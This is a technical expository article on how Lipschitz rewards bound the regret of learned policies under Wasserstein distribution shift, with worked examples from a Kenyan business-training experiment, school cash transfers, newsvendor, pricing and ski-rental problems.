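# Lipschitz rewards and regret under Wasserstein distribution shift in policy learning

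## Outcomes, rewards, regret and the distance between distributions

Policy learning uses data to estimate a rule for choosing actions, such as which patients should receive a drug. Most of its theory is for the case where the people to whom the rule will apply follow the same probability distribution as the people in the data. Under distribution shift, the two distributions differ. This can increase the policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available policy. If the reward is Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the outcome changes the reward at most in proportion, the extra regret is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. That distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

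McKenzie and Puerto (2021), in *Growing Markets through Business Training for Female Entrepreneurs*, randomised a business-training programme in rural Kenya, first across markets and then across firms within them. Trained firms had higher sales and profits three years later. Adjaho and Christensen (2022), in *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, used 2,009 firms from this experiment to work out who should receive the training. They considered rules that train a firm if its weekly profit before the experiment was within a given interval. The interval that did best in the data was 40 to 3,034 Kenyan shillings (KSh), which excludes only the least and most profitable firms, about 2% of the sample.

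A government that adopts this rule four years later applies it to a different population. Untrained firms earned an average of 1,467 KSh one year after the training and 1,493 KSh three years after it, in constant prices, a rise of about 13 KSh a year. At that rate, average earnings would rise by roughly 50 KSh over four years, compared with an average gain from training of 157 KSh. This estimate is rough because it uses only two survey rounds from a single experiment. It also covers only the average, and the profits of particular kinds of firm may have changed much more.

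### Policies, values and regret

An outcome z is the random result of acting, such as a patient's health, a firm's profit, or the next state of a system. In treatment problems, it helps to let z include everything relevant about a person or firm. For each Kenyan firm, z includes the characteristic x (profit before the experiment), the profit y₀ the firm would earn without training, and the profit y₁ it would earn with training. Statisticians call y₀ and y₁ potential outcomes because nobody observes both for the same firm.

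A policy π maps what the decision-maker observes to an action. Here π(x) = 1 means "train" and π(x) = 0 means "do not train". The reward r_π(z) is the quantity the decision-maker wants to be large, and in this case it is simply the profit that results:

r_π(z) = y₁ if π(x) = 1, and y₀ if π(x) = 0.

The value of a policy is its expected reward when z follows a distribution P:

V(π; P) = E_P[r_π(z)].

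P always denotes the training distribution, from which the data come, and Q the deployment distribution, under which the policy operates. Adjaho and Christensen refer to experimental and target populations, and they call value "welfare". Machine-learning papers usually refer to "source" and "target" domains.

Regret compares a policy with the best policy in some class Π, under one and the same distribution:

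R(π; P) = sup over π′ in Π of V(π′; P), minus V(π; P).

Value and regret can respond differently to a shift. If a class contains only two policies, "train everyone" and "train no one", the Kenyan averages give them values of about 1,624 and 1,467 KSh, so training no one has a regret of 157 KSh. If every firm earned 50 KSh more, trained or not, both values would rise by 50 and neither regret would change. If only the untrained profit rose by 50, the gain from training would fall to 107 KSh, and so would the regret of training no one.

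### Smoothness and the distance between outcomes

To say that a reward changes gradually, one first needs a distance between outcomes. A metric d gives each pair of outcomes a non-negative number. It is zero only when the two coincide, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third point never makes the journey shorter. For treatment problems Adjaho and Christensen add up the differences,

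d(z, z̃) = |y₀ − ỹ₀| + |y₁ − ỹ₁| + b(x, x̃),

where b is a metric on characteristics.

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L for which

|f(z) − f(z̃)| ≤ L · d(z, z̃) for all z and z̃.

A reward equal to 16% of profit has L = 0.16. A reward equal to profit up to a cap of 3,000 KSh, and constant above it, has L = 1 despite the kink at the cap, because a Lipschitz function need not be differentiable everywhere. A bonus of 1 that a firm earns only when its profit reaches 1,500 KSh is not Lipschitz for any finite L, because the reward changes by 1 between profits that are arbitrarily close together, such as 1,499.99 and 1,500. The square z² has L = 2M on the interval from −M to M, but no finite constant on the whole line.

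Hölder continuity is a weaker condition that bounds the change in a function by a constant times d(z, z̃)^α, with α below one. The square root on [0, 1] is the standard example. Its slope grows without bound near zero, so it is not Lipschitz, but it is Hölder with α = 1/2.

Whether a reward is smooth depends on the variable considered. For a Kenyan firm inside the training interval, the reward changes one for one with the profit y₁. As a function of the earlier profit x, the same reward switches from y₁ to y₀ at 3,034 KSh, where it may jump by any amount.

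### Moving one distribution onto another

A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of two outcomes, z and z̃, with z following P and z̃ following Q. It can be read as a plan for moving probability mass. When there are finitely many outcomes, it is a table of non-negative numbers whose row sums give P and whose column sums give Q. A plan may split the mass at one point among several destinations. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, using an example in which a single point must turn into two points of half the weight. No one-to-one assignment can do this, but a coupling can send half the mass to each point.

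The Wasserstein distance W1 is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan, and W2 squares the distances before averaging and then takes the root:

W1(P, Q) = inf over couplings of E[d(z, z̃)]

W2(P, Q) = (inf over couplings of E[d(z, z̃)²])^(1/2)

If all the mass moves by one unit, both distances equal 1. If 1% of it moves by 100 units and the rest does not move, W1 is still 1 but W2 is 10. W2 therefore gives more weight to rare, long moves, and it is never smaller than W1. W1 is finite when outcomes have a finite average distance from some fixed point, and W2 is finite when the average squared distance is also finite.

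The choice of metric matters a good deal. If every Kenyan firm would earn 50 KSh more both with and without training, the metric above counts both changes and W1 is 100, although regret does not change. A large W1 therefore allows for a large loss but does not imply one. The choice of units matters less, because measuring a distance in kilometres instead of miles multiplies W1 by about 1.6 and divides the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so their product stays the same.

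The transport problem behind the Wasserstein distance is much older than policy learning. In 1781, Gaspard Monge asked how to move earth from excavations to embankments at the least cost, with all the earth from each spot going to a single destination. Leonid Kantorovich posed the general problem, which allows mass to split, in a 1942 note. According to Vershik's history of the subject, *Kantorovich metric*, that note already contained the dual problem and a test for whether a plan is optimal. Kantorovich and his pupil G. Sh. Rubinstein later connected the distance to Lipschitz functions. A recollection in *L.V.Kantorovich and Linear Programming* (2007) says that Rubinstein described this connection in the spring of 1957. Their duality theorem, which the bound for Lipschitz rewards relies on, equates W1 with the largest difference between a function's means under P and Q, over all functions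 with Lipschitz constant 1. The distance has many names because other mathematicians rediscovered it several times. "Wasserstein" comes from Leonid Vaserstein, whose work on Markov processes led Roland Dobrushin to coin the term in 1970.

A distance between distributions also lets us evaluate a policy π over every distribution Q within ε of P. The worst-case value of π is the lowest V(π; Q) over this set, and its worst-case regret is the highest R(π; Q), with the best policy recomputed for each Q. The two criteria can favour different policies, because a shock that lowers every firm's profits by the same amount, whether or not the firm was trained, lowers a policy's value but does not change its regret.

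### Why not a more familiar distance?

Statisticians have many other ways to compare distributions, and Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, set out ten of them with the relations between them. Total variation is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event. It too has a coupling form, as the smallest possible probability that z and z̃ differ. How far apart they are when they differ plays no part. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages a logarithm of probability ratios,

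KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(z) log(Q(z)/P(z)),

and is not a metric, because it is not symmetric and violates the triangle inequality. It is infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to something that P rules out.

The November 2026 version of Adjaho and Christensen's paper gives a numerical example in which a cash-transfer programme aims to improve children's schooling, and x is a household's distance from school in miles. The experiment takes place in a middle-income country with distribution P. Q describes another middle-income country, Q′ a low-income country where most households live ten miles from school, and P′ an alternative experiment without any distant households. At every distance in every population, all children score 50 without the transfer. With it, half score 80 and the other half still score 50.

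| Population | 1 mile | 2 miles | 10 miles | Total variation from P | KL from P | W1 from P | KL from P′ | W1 from P′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.90 |
| Q | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.70 | 1.456 | 0.70 | infinite | 1.40 |
| Q′ | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.70 | 1.456 | 5.60 | infinite | 6.50 |
| P′ | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.139 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Both Q and Q′ come from P by moving 70% of households out of the two-mile group. In Q they move by one mile, so W1 is 0.7 × 1 = 0.70. In Q′ they move by eight, so W1 is 0.7 × 8 = 5.60. KL divergence and total variation are the same for Q and Q′ because they depend only on the probabilities, not the mileages. The last row also shows that KL divergence is asymmetric, since the divergence of P′ from P is 0.139 and that of P from P′ is infinite. An analysis that guards against all populations within some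 finite KL divergence of P′ would never include a country with households ten miles from school, but an analysis based on W1 can.

Whether W1 gives the better ranking depends on the reward, and the same table contains an example of each case. One rule pays transfers only to households within two miles. The transfer raises scores by 15 points on average at every distance, so the rule loses an average of 15 points for each household it leaves out, compared with paying everyone. Its regret is 1.5 points under P, 1.5 under Q and 12 under Q′, in line with W1. A rule that leaves out only the households at one mile also has a regret of 1.5 under P, but 12 under Q and 1.5 under Q′. Regret is now highest in Q, the country that W1 puts closest to P, because this rule's reward can change by 30 points over a single mile.

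The mileage scale is an assumption. If only proportional differences in distance matter, so that going from one mile to two matters as much as going from five to ten, then d should use the logarithm of distance. W1 from P is then about 0.49 for Q and 1.13 for Q′, and the ratio between them falls from eight to one to little more than two to one. Zhu and colleagues likewise stress that the usefulness of transport distances depends heavily on the cost the analyst assigns to each move.

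Convergence in W1 does not imply convergence in total variation, or vice versa, as two sequences in *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) show. The first puts probability 1/n at the point n and the rest at zero. Its total variation distance from a point mass at zero is 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows, but its W1 distance stays at 1 because the mass 1/n lies at distance n. The second has density 1 + sin(2πnx) on [0, 1], which oscillates faster as n grows. Its W1 distance from the uniform distribution is 1/(2πn), which goes to zero, but its total variation distance stays at 1/π, about 0.32.

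### Shifts in characteristics, in outcomes and in dynamics

A shift in characteristics, known in machine learning as covariate shift, changes who is in the population. In the school example, more households live far away, but a household at a given distance responds to the transfer exactly as before. An analyst who knows the new distribution of characteristics can correct for the shift by weighting each person in the data by the ratio of the new density to the old one at x. The correction fails if the experiment has nobody at ten miles, because there are no observations there to reweight.

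Reweighting also relies on a stronger premise, that people with the same characteristics have the same distribution of potential outcomes in both populations. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this premise outcome transportability and treats it as doubtful even for trials with well-controlled selection and treatment assignment. When the premise fails, the distribution of outcomes given characteristics differs between the populations, which is known in machine learning as concept shift. In medicine, this can happen when the standard of care changes. A model from the original trial may then rank patients in the wrong order even when the new patients have much the same characteristics, a danger that *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026) describes as mechanism shift. A related problem arises when an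 experiment records test scores but the policymaker cares about a child's whole education.

These two shifts cannot always be clearly separated. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that if nobody in the training population has characteristic x, the training distribution leaves the outcomes at x undetermined, so the shift in outcomes given x is undefined there. They instead couple the two distributions of characteristics, matching each training point mostly with nearby deployment points, and average the W1 distance between the matched points' outcome distributions. A small entropy penalty makes the coupling unique. The resulting measure is well defined and can be estimated from data. However, if outcomes vary with x in the same way in both populations, matched points with different x still have different outcome distributions, so the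 measure is positive even though there is no concept shift.

In some problems, each decision changes the situation for the next. An example is reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting. The distribution shift can then affect the dynamics, which are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. For example, a robot that trained in a simulator with the wrong friction faces a shift in dynamics. At a single step, this is a shift in outcomes given characteristics, with the current state as the characteristic and the next state as the outcome. But the shift recurs at every step, and it also changes which states the robot reaches later.

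Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish changes in dynamics from changes in the initial state, the agent's observations, how its chosen actions are carried out and the reward. They also distinguish changes in dynamics from gaps in the data, since a newly learned policy may reach states that the training data hardly cover even when the environment has not changed. In their experiments with three learning algorithms in small grid worlds, the ranking of the algorithms depended on which component changed, so success under one kind of shift is weak evidence of success under another.

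### Linear in the shift, linear in time, and bounded

A regret bound that is linear in the shift has the form

R(π; Q) ≤ R(π; P) + C · W1(P, Q),

with a constant C that does not depend on Q. Halving the distance halves the extra regret that the bound allows. Time does not come into it.

Regret can grow linearly with time when decisions are repeated. In the multi-armed bandit problem, an agent picks one of several actions, or arms, at each step and receives a random reward. An arm's gap is how far its mean reward lies below that of the best arm. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013), in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, write the cumulative regret as the sum over arms of each arm's gap times the expected number of times the agent picks it. An agent that always picks an arm with a gap of 0.5 has a regret of 500 after 1,000 steps and 5,000 after 10,000.

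An agent that learns can do far better, but without prior knowledge of the arms, its regret must still grow like the logarithm of n in the long run. Bubeck and colleagues proved that if there are two arms and the agent knows the best mean and the gap Δ in advance, a simple policy keeps cumulative regret below Δ + 16/Δ however long it runs. For a gap of 0.5, this bound is 32.5. The bandit literature calls regret bounded when it stays below a constant that does not depend on n.

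One policy can fit several of these descriptions at once. Suppose a fixed policy has regret of 20 KSh per firm per week after a shift. Its total regret per firm after n weeks is 20n KSh, which is linear in time, even if weekly regret has a bound that is linear in the shift. The regret of a single decision is also trivially bounded when rewards lie in a fixed range. With rewards between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 1 under any Q, so a bound that is linear in the shift improves on that limit only while R(π; P) + C · W1(P, Q) is below 1.

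## Why a Lipschitz reward makes regret grow at most linearly with the shift

If the reward of every policy in the class has Lipschitz constant L, then a policy's regret under Q exceeds its regret under P by at most 2L · W1(P, Q). The proof bounds how much a single policy's value can change between P and Q, then applies that bound to both the chosen policy and the best policy in the class under Q.

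### The change in one policy's value

Let r_π have Lipschitz constant L under the metric d, and take any coupling of P and Q, with z following P and z̃ following Q. Then

|V(π; P) − V(π; Q)| = |E[r_π(z) − r_π(z̃)]|

≤ E|r_π(z) − r_π(z̃)|

≤ L · E[d(z, z̃)].

The first line holds because the two means depend only on the marginals P and Q, however z and z̃ depend on each other. The second holds because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values. The third applies the Lipschitz condition to each pair. The left-hand side is the same for every coupling, so we can choose the cheapest one, which gives

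|V(π; P) − V(π; Q)| ≤ L · W1(P, Q).

For example, if the reward is 16% of profit and the distribution of profit moves by 50 KSh in W1, the value changes by at most 8 KSh. Because W1 never exceeds W2, the bound also holds with W2 in place of W1.

The argument also gives a weaker bound for rewards that are only roughly smooth. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) considers functions that change between two points by at most L times the distance plus a constant M. Profit rounded to the nearest 10 KSh is one example, with L = 1 and M = 10. The same coupling then bounds the change in value by L · W1(P, Q) + M, where M does not shrink as Q approaches P.

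### The distance as the largest possible change in value

For any two distributions, some reward changes by as much as the bound allows. This follows from Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality:

W1(P, Q) = sup of E_P[f(z)] − E_Q[f(z)] over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

The value bound with L = 1 already shows that no such function can have a gap larger than W1. The harder part is to show that the gaps get all the way up to W1. The proof in *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) starts from a more general duality theorem, in which W1 is the largest value of E_P[f(z)] + E_Q[g(z̃)] over pairs of functions with f(z) + g(z̃) ≤ d(z, z̃). For a fixed f, the best choice of g is

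g(z̃) = inf over z of d(z, z̃) − f(z).

By the triangle inequality, d(z, z̃) − f(z) changes by at most the distance that z̃ moves, so g has Lipschitz constant at most 1. The best f for this g also has Lipschitz constant at most 1, and the best g for that f is −f. Substituting −f for g leaves only one function and gives the formula above.

Duality can also be used to check a calculation of W1. As *Functional Analysis* (2021) points out, any coupling gives an upper bound on W1 and any function with Lipschitz constant 1 gives a lower bound, so if the two agree, both are optimal. In the school example, Q has 80% of households at one mile from school, 10% at two miles and 10% at ten, while P′ has 20% at one mile and 80% at two. Moving 60% of households from one mile to two, and 10% from ten miles to two, turns Q into P′. The distance moved, averaged over all households, is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 =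 1.4 miles. The function |x − 2| has a mean of 1.6 under Q and 0.2 under P′, and this difference is also 1.4, so W1 is 1.4.

The average distance to school differs by only 0.2 miles between these two populations, because moves in opposite directions largely cancel. If the reward falls by one point per mile, the average reward would change by 0.2 points, far less than the 1.4 the bound allows.

### From value to regret

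Let π be the chosen policy and π′ any rival in the class Π. The rival's lead under Q is the sum of three differences:

V(π′; Q) − V(π; Q) = [V(π′; Q) − V(π′; P)] + [V(π′; P) − V(π; P)] + [V(π; P) − V(π; Q)].

The value bound limits the first and last brackets to L · W1(P, Q) each. The middle bracket is the rival's lead in training, which cannot exceed R(π; P). Taking the supremum over all rivals gives

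R(π; Q) ≤ R(π; P) + 2L · W1(P, Q).

One L accounts for a fall in the value of the chosen policy, and the other for a rise in the value of the best alternative policy. L has to hold for every policy in the class, since any of them might be the best one under Q.

*Beyond IID* (Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki, 2022) uses this decomposition for a decision-maker who takes the best action for the training distribution. The middle bracket is then never positive, so regret is at most 2Lε for any shift of size up to ε.

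They also show that a cleverer policy cannot in general make regret grow more slowly than linearly. Their example is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller chooses how much to stock before knowing demand. Each unit of unmet demand costs c_u and each unsold unit costs c_o, so the Lipschitz constant L is the larger of the two. With unlimited data and a small ε, ordering the amount that would have been best for the past data has a worst-case regret of at most 2 · max(c_u, c_o) · ε. Every policy that relies on the data has a worst-case regret of at least (c_u + c_o) · ε/2. If both costs are 1, the worst-case regret of the best policy is between ε and 2ε. The seller cannot avoid this regret because the same data are compatible with future demand distributions for which different orders are best.

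### How a lead in training protects a policy

Suppose action A yields an outcome of 5, action B yields 4.8, and the reward is twice the outcome, so the Lipschitz constant L is 2. The rewards are 10 and 9.6, so A is the better choice. Now let each outcome move by up to ε, and measure the shift by the larger of the two moves. The worst case for someone who has chosen A is that A's outcome falls by ε and B's rises by ε.

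| Shift ε | Value of A | Value of B | Regret of choosing A | 2Lε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

At ε = 0.3 the regret is 0.8. This is 2Lε = 1.2 minus 0.4, the amount by which A outperforms B in training.

The general rule comes from keeping the middle bracket of the decomposition. If π leads every rival by at least Δ under P, then

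R(π; Q) ≤ max(0, 2L · W1(P, Q) − Δ).

A policy that beats the alternatives by Δ therefore has no regret until the shift exceeds Δ/(2L), which is 0.1 in the table. In the Kenyan example, training everyone beats training no one by 157 KSh and L is 1, so training everyone remains better for any shift up to 78.5 KSh. A rise of 50 KSh in untrained profits alone is within that limit.

Many policy classes have no such gap. If the best order is 100 newspapers, for example, orders of 99 and 101 do almost as well. How far the best decision can move then depends on how quickly value falls away from it. *Pure Characteristics Demand Models and Distributionally Robust Mathematical Programs* (2021) proves, for one family of such problems, that the optimal value moves by at most L · W1. Under the training distribution, the new optimal decision is worse than the old one by at most 2L · W1. If a decision at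 distance t from the training optimum loses at least t², the new optimum is therefore within √(2L · W1) of the old one.

In smooth problems, regret can grow much more slowly than the linear bound. Suppose the task is to forecast z, with squared error as the loss. The best forecast is the mean, and if the mean moves by δ, the old forecast has a regret of δ². A shift of 0.1 therefore gives a regret of only 0.01. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, prove that worst-case regret grows with the square of a small W2 shift whenever the loss is smooth, the best decision is unique and expected loss curves upwards around it. If several decisions tie for best and their losses respond differently to the outcome, regret grows linearly even for small shifts. In the two-action example, if A and B both yield 5, regret is 4ε for every ε.

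### Whether the reward has to be Lipschitz

A linear bound on the change in value that holds for all distributions requires a Lipschitz reward. Let P put all its mass on a single outcome z and Q all its mass on z̃. P and Q have only one coupling, so W1(P, Q) = d(z, z̃), and the change in value is |r_π(z) − r_π(z̃)|. If this change never exceeds C · W1(P, Q), then r_π has a Lipschitz constant of at most C. Besbes and colleagues cite a 1997 theorem by Alfred Müller that the functions whose means under two distributions never differ by more than the W1 distance between them are exactly those with Lipschitz constant at most 1. If the reward jumps, the value may still change little between two particular distributions, for instance if neither has much mass near the jump.

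Bounding regret requires a weaker condition than a Lipschitz reward, because regret depends only on differences in value between policies. Suppose that each Kenyan firm pays a flat tax of 200 KSh if its profit x before the programme was at least 1,500 KSh, whether or not it receives training. If x rises from 1,499 to 1,500 KSh for every firm and nothing else changes, W1 is only 1, but the value of every policy that treats all firms alike falls by 200. The regret of training no one remains 157 KSh, because the tax lowers the value of training everyone by the same amount.

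What matters for regret is the difference h = r_π′ − r_π between two policies' rewards. If D is a Lipschitz constant for all such differences, then

V(π′; Q) − V(π; Q) = E_Q[h(z)] ≤ E_P[h(z)] + D · W1(P, Q) ≤ R(π; P) + D · W1(P, Q),

and the supremum over rivals gives R(π; Q) ≤ R(π; P) + D · W1(P, Q). When each reward has constant L, D is at most 2L, and it can be smaller. In some treatment problems, for example, D equals L and the factor 2 drops to 1.

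In squared-error forecasting, the loss (θ − z)² has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole line, so the bound with 2L does not apply. The gap argument still applies, because the difference between the losses of forecasts θ and β is θ² − β² − 2(θ − β)z, which is linear in z with slope 2|θ − β| in absolute value. If θ is the training mean, its expected loss in training is lower than that of β by (β − θ)². After a shift, the expected loss of β can therefore be lower than that of θ by at most 2|β − θ| · W1 − (β − θ)². This bound is largest when |β − θ| = W1, where it equals W1², so the gap argument recovers the quadratic growth of regret.

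Lipschitz differences between policies' rewards are also necessary for a linear bound on regret to hold for every policy in the class and all distributions. When all the mass is at z, the regret of π is the best reward available at z minus r_π(z). If the bound holds with constant C, each policy's regret is a Lipschitz function of z with constant C. Subtracting one policy's regret from another's cancels the best reward, so the difference between their rewards has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2C.

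### Bounded rewards, units and the choice of metric

When rewards lie between 0 and B and the policy was optimal in training, the regret bound of 2L · W1 is tighter than the trivial cap of B only while W1 is below B/(2L). For example, a bonus that rises linearly from 0 at a profit of 1,490 KSh to 1 at 1,500 KSh is Lipschitz with L = 0.1 per KSh, so the bound reaches the cap at a shift of only 5 KSh. Replacing a jump with a steep ramp makes a reward Lipschitz, but the bound is still not useful for shifts wider than the ramp.

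L has units of reward per unit of distance, so it means little by itself. A change of units cancels in the product L · W1, but a change of metric generally does not. Suppose a reward falls by one point per mile from school. With distances in miles, L is 1, and the bounds on the change in value from P are 0.70 points for Q and 5.60 for Q′. Both equal the actual size of the change. With the logarithm of distance, the reward changes fastest between two miles and ten, by 8 points over a log distance of 1.61, so L is about 4.97. The bound for Q′ is still 5.60, but the bound for Q rises to about 2.4. A metric works best when the reward changes at a similar rate everywhere under it.

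*Stability of Two-Stage Stochastic Programs Under Problem-Dependent Costs* (2026) warns that tailoring the cost of moving mass to the problem breaks the established stability theory if the resulting cost is not a distance, because the link between transport and Lipschitz functions relies on that property.

### The steepest slope and the typical slope

The Lipschitz constant is a worst case over all pairs of outcomes, including outcomes that almost never occur. The bound it gives can still be exact for the worst-case value over a W1 ball, which contains all distributions within W1 distance ε of P. Suppose the reward is profit capped at 3,000 KSh and every firm earns 4,000 KSh. Small changes in profit then don't affect the reward, but a W1 shift of size ε can also consist of a fraction ε/D of firms losing D each. The average reward then falls by ε(1 − 1,000/D), which approaches ε as D grows.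 If losses have no limit, the worst-case fall is therefore Lε with L = 1, although the slope at 4,000 KSh is zero. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) proves that the worst case equals the Lipschitz bound whenever the loss function keeps its steepest slope out to infinity, as it does here.

W2 penalizes such long moves heavily. In the worst distribution in a W2 ball of radius ε = 50 KSh, 0.0625% of firms lose 2,000 KSh each, and the average reward falls by only 0.625 KSh, compared with up to 50 KSh in a W1 ball of the same radius.

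Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, give the general formula for small shifts and smooth functions. In a W2 ball of radius ε, the largest change in value is approximately

ε · (E_P[|∇r_π(z)|²])^(1/2),

where ∇r_π is the gradient, or simply the slope if z is a single number. Suppose that the slope is 1 at 99% of outcomes and 20 at the other 1%. The root-mean-square slope is √(0.99 + 4) ≈ 2.2, while L is at least 20. Moving every outcome by ε in the same direction would change the value by only about 1.2ε if the reward increases throughout. For a Wasserstein distance of order p > 1, the formula replaces the square by the power q = p/(p − 1). As p approaches 1, q goes to infinity and the average approaches the steepest slope found under P.

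The formula is exact only in the limit of small shifts. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) gives a version for shifts of any size. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant H, the change in value over a W2 ball is at most ε times the root-mean-square slope, plus Hε². A user who knows that the shift is small in W2 can therefore replace L with the root-mean-square slope and add only the small term Hε². Knowing only that W1 is small doesn't justify this replacement, because a few outcomes may still have moved very far.

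The bound can also be tightened somewhat under W1 itself. In the coupling proof, z always comes from P, so L only has to cover pairs in which one outcome can occur in training. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) uses such a constant, measured from the observed data points. For example, the square root of z is not Lipschitz near zero, but if no training outcome is below 1, moving from z to z̃ changes the root by |z − z̃|/(√z + √z̃), which is at most |z − z̃|, so a constant of 1 is enough.

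In practice L is often unknown. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) emphasises that L is hard to compute for a general loss function, and an overestimate loosens the bound further. The true L may also be very large. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that falls over after a slight push to one leg and then collects low rewards for a long time.

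A newsvendor example from Fiechtner and Blanchet shows how loose the regret bound can be. Newspapers cost 0.1 and sell for 2, and demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best order for a sample of 1,000 demands is 116.6, and its worst-case regret over a W2 ball of radius 10 is 6.04. Profit changes by at most 2 per unit of demand, so L is 2 and the bound 2Lε is 40. Working with the difference between the profits of two orders halves the bound to 20, because that difference also has Lipschitz constant 2. The worst-case regret is still lower than this, mainly because the difference changes with demand only between the two order quantities.

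## Rewards that jump, and bounds that do not need smoothness

The linear regret bound requires rewards, or at least differences between rewards, to change gradually with the outcome. This condition fails for posted prices. A seller offers a good at price x, and a buyer who values it at v pays x if v ≥ x and otherwise leaves. Revenue jumps from 0 to x when v reaches x.

Suppose every buyer in the data values the good at 10, so the best price is 10. If every value then falls by 0.01, W1 is only 0.01, but nobody buys at 10. A price of 9.99 would have earned 9.99, so the seller's regret is 9.99. A fall of 0.0001 would leave a regret of 9.9999, so no bound that shrinks to zero with W1 can hold for this seller.

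A seller who expects a shift of up to ε can charge 10 − δ instead. This gives up δ on every sale and still loses any buyer whose value falls by more than δ. If a share s of buyers did so, the average move would be more than sδ, so s can be at most ε/δ. Revenue is then at least

(10 − δ)(1 − ε/δ) ≥ 10 − δ − 10ε/δ.

The total loss, δ + 10ε/δ, is smallest when its two terms are equal, at δ = √(10ε), where it equals 2√(10ε). For ε = 0.01, the best margin is about 0.32 and the loss is about 0.6.

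| Margin δ | Price | Largest share of buyers lost | Lowest revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.99 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.90 | 10% | 8.91 |
| 0.32 | 9.68 | 3.1% | 9.38 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 1% | 8.91 |

Regret is only slightly larger than this loss, because no price can earn more than the buyers' average value, which is at most 10.01 after the shift. But the loss now grows with the square root of the shift, so when the shift is 100 times smaller, the loss is only ten times smaller.

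### Past data that differ from the future

Besbes and colleagues place this example in a general model. A decision-maker sees n independent past outcomes. Each may come from a different distribution, but all of these distributions lie within ε of the future distribution Q. A policy's worst-case regret is its highest expected regret over every possible Q and every allowed choice of the n past distributions. Most of their results are for the limit as n goes to infinity, where sampling error disappears and only the shift matters. They assume the decision-maker can work out what any action would have earned on any past outcome. A shop that recorded only whether customers bought at its old price could not do this.

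The central policy in the analysis is sample average approximation (SAA), which takes the action with the best average result on the data. SAA doesn't account for a possible shift or require the value of ε.

With little data, it matters that the past distributions can differ from each other. The paper's example is a version of the ski-rental problem, in which a skier pays 1 per day to rent skis or a fixed price to buy them, without knowing how long the trip will last. Suppose skis cost 5, trips last two, three or eight days, and the data contain one two-day trip and one eight-day trip. Buying at once costs 5 on average, and so does always renting. Renting for two days and then buying if the trip continues costs 2 on the short trip and 7 on the long one, or 4.5 on average, so SAA chooses this rule. If the next trip lasts three days, the rule costs 7, while renting throughout would have cost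 3. The regret of 4 is the highest possible here, and it arises only from this pair of past trips. The data always contain this pair if one past distribution has only two-day trips and the other only eight-day trips, but two draws from a single distribution produce it at most half the time.

With unlimited data, the extra freedom no longer matters. The observed frequencies approach the average of the past distributions, which is also within ε of Q. So for any policy that does not depend on the sample size, worst-case regret in the limit is no higher than if the policy were given a single past distribution P exactly, where P can be any distribution within a distance just above ε of Q. Besbes and colleagues prove this for bounded rewards and any distance with two properties, which W1 has when outcomes lie in a bounded interval.

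### Newsvendor, pricing and ski rental

Besbes and colleagues compare W1 with total variation and with the Kolmogorov distance. The Kolmogorov distance applies to outcomes that are single numbers, and is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the shares of P and Q at or below the threshold. A W1 ball of radius ε allows every outcome to be wrong by ε, while a Kolmogorov ball of the same radius allows a fraction ε of outcomes to be wrong by any amount.

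The newsvendor's cost is Lipschitz in demand, because only its slope changes when demand passes the order quantity. In pricing, the buyer's value affects the reward only through whether they buy, and a tiny drop in value can turn a sale at price x into no sale. In ski rental, a trip that ends just before the planned purchase costs only the rent, but a trip that lasts a moment longer adds the full price b of the skis. The difference between two policies' rewards also jumps in pricing and ski rental, so the weaker condition for a linear regret bound fails there too.

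The table gives the order of worst-case regret with unlimited data and small ε, when outcomes lie between 0 and M.

| Problem | Policy | Kolmogorov or total variation | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor | SAA | Mε | ε |
| Newsvendor | best possible | Mε | ε |
| Pricing | SAA | Mε | M, however small ε is |
| Pricing | best possible | Mε | √(Mε) |
| Ski rental | SAA | Mε | constant, however small ε is |
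| Ski rental | best possible | ε, up to a logarithm | √ε |

For the newsvendor, SAA achieves the best possible rate under all three distances. Under Kolmogorov distance and total variation, its regret is at most 2 · max(c_u, c_o) · Mε, and every policy has a worst-case regret of at least (c_u + c_o) · Mε/2. To illustrate the lower bound, suppose both costs are 1 and past demand is 0 or M with equal probability, while the future probability of M could be 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. Ordering x has a regret of 2(M − x)ε in the first case and 2xε in the second. These add up to 2Mε, so for any order at least one of them is Mε or more.

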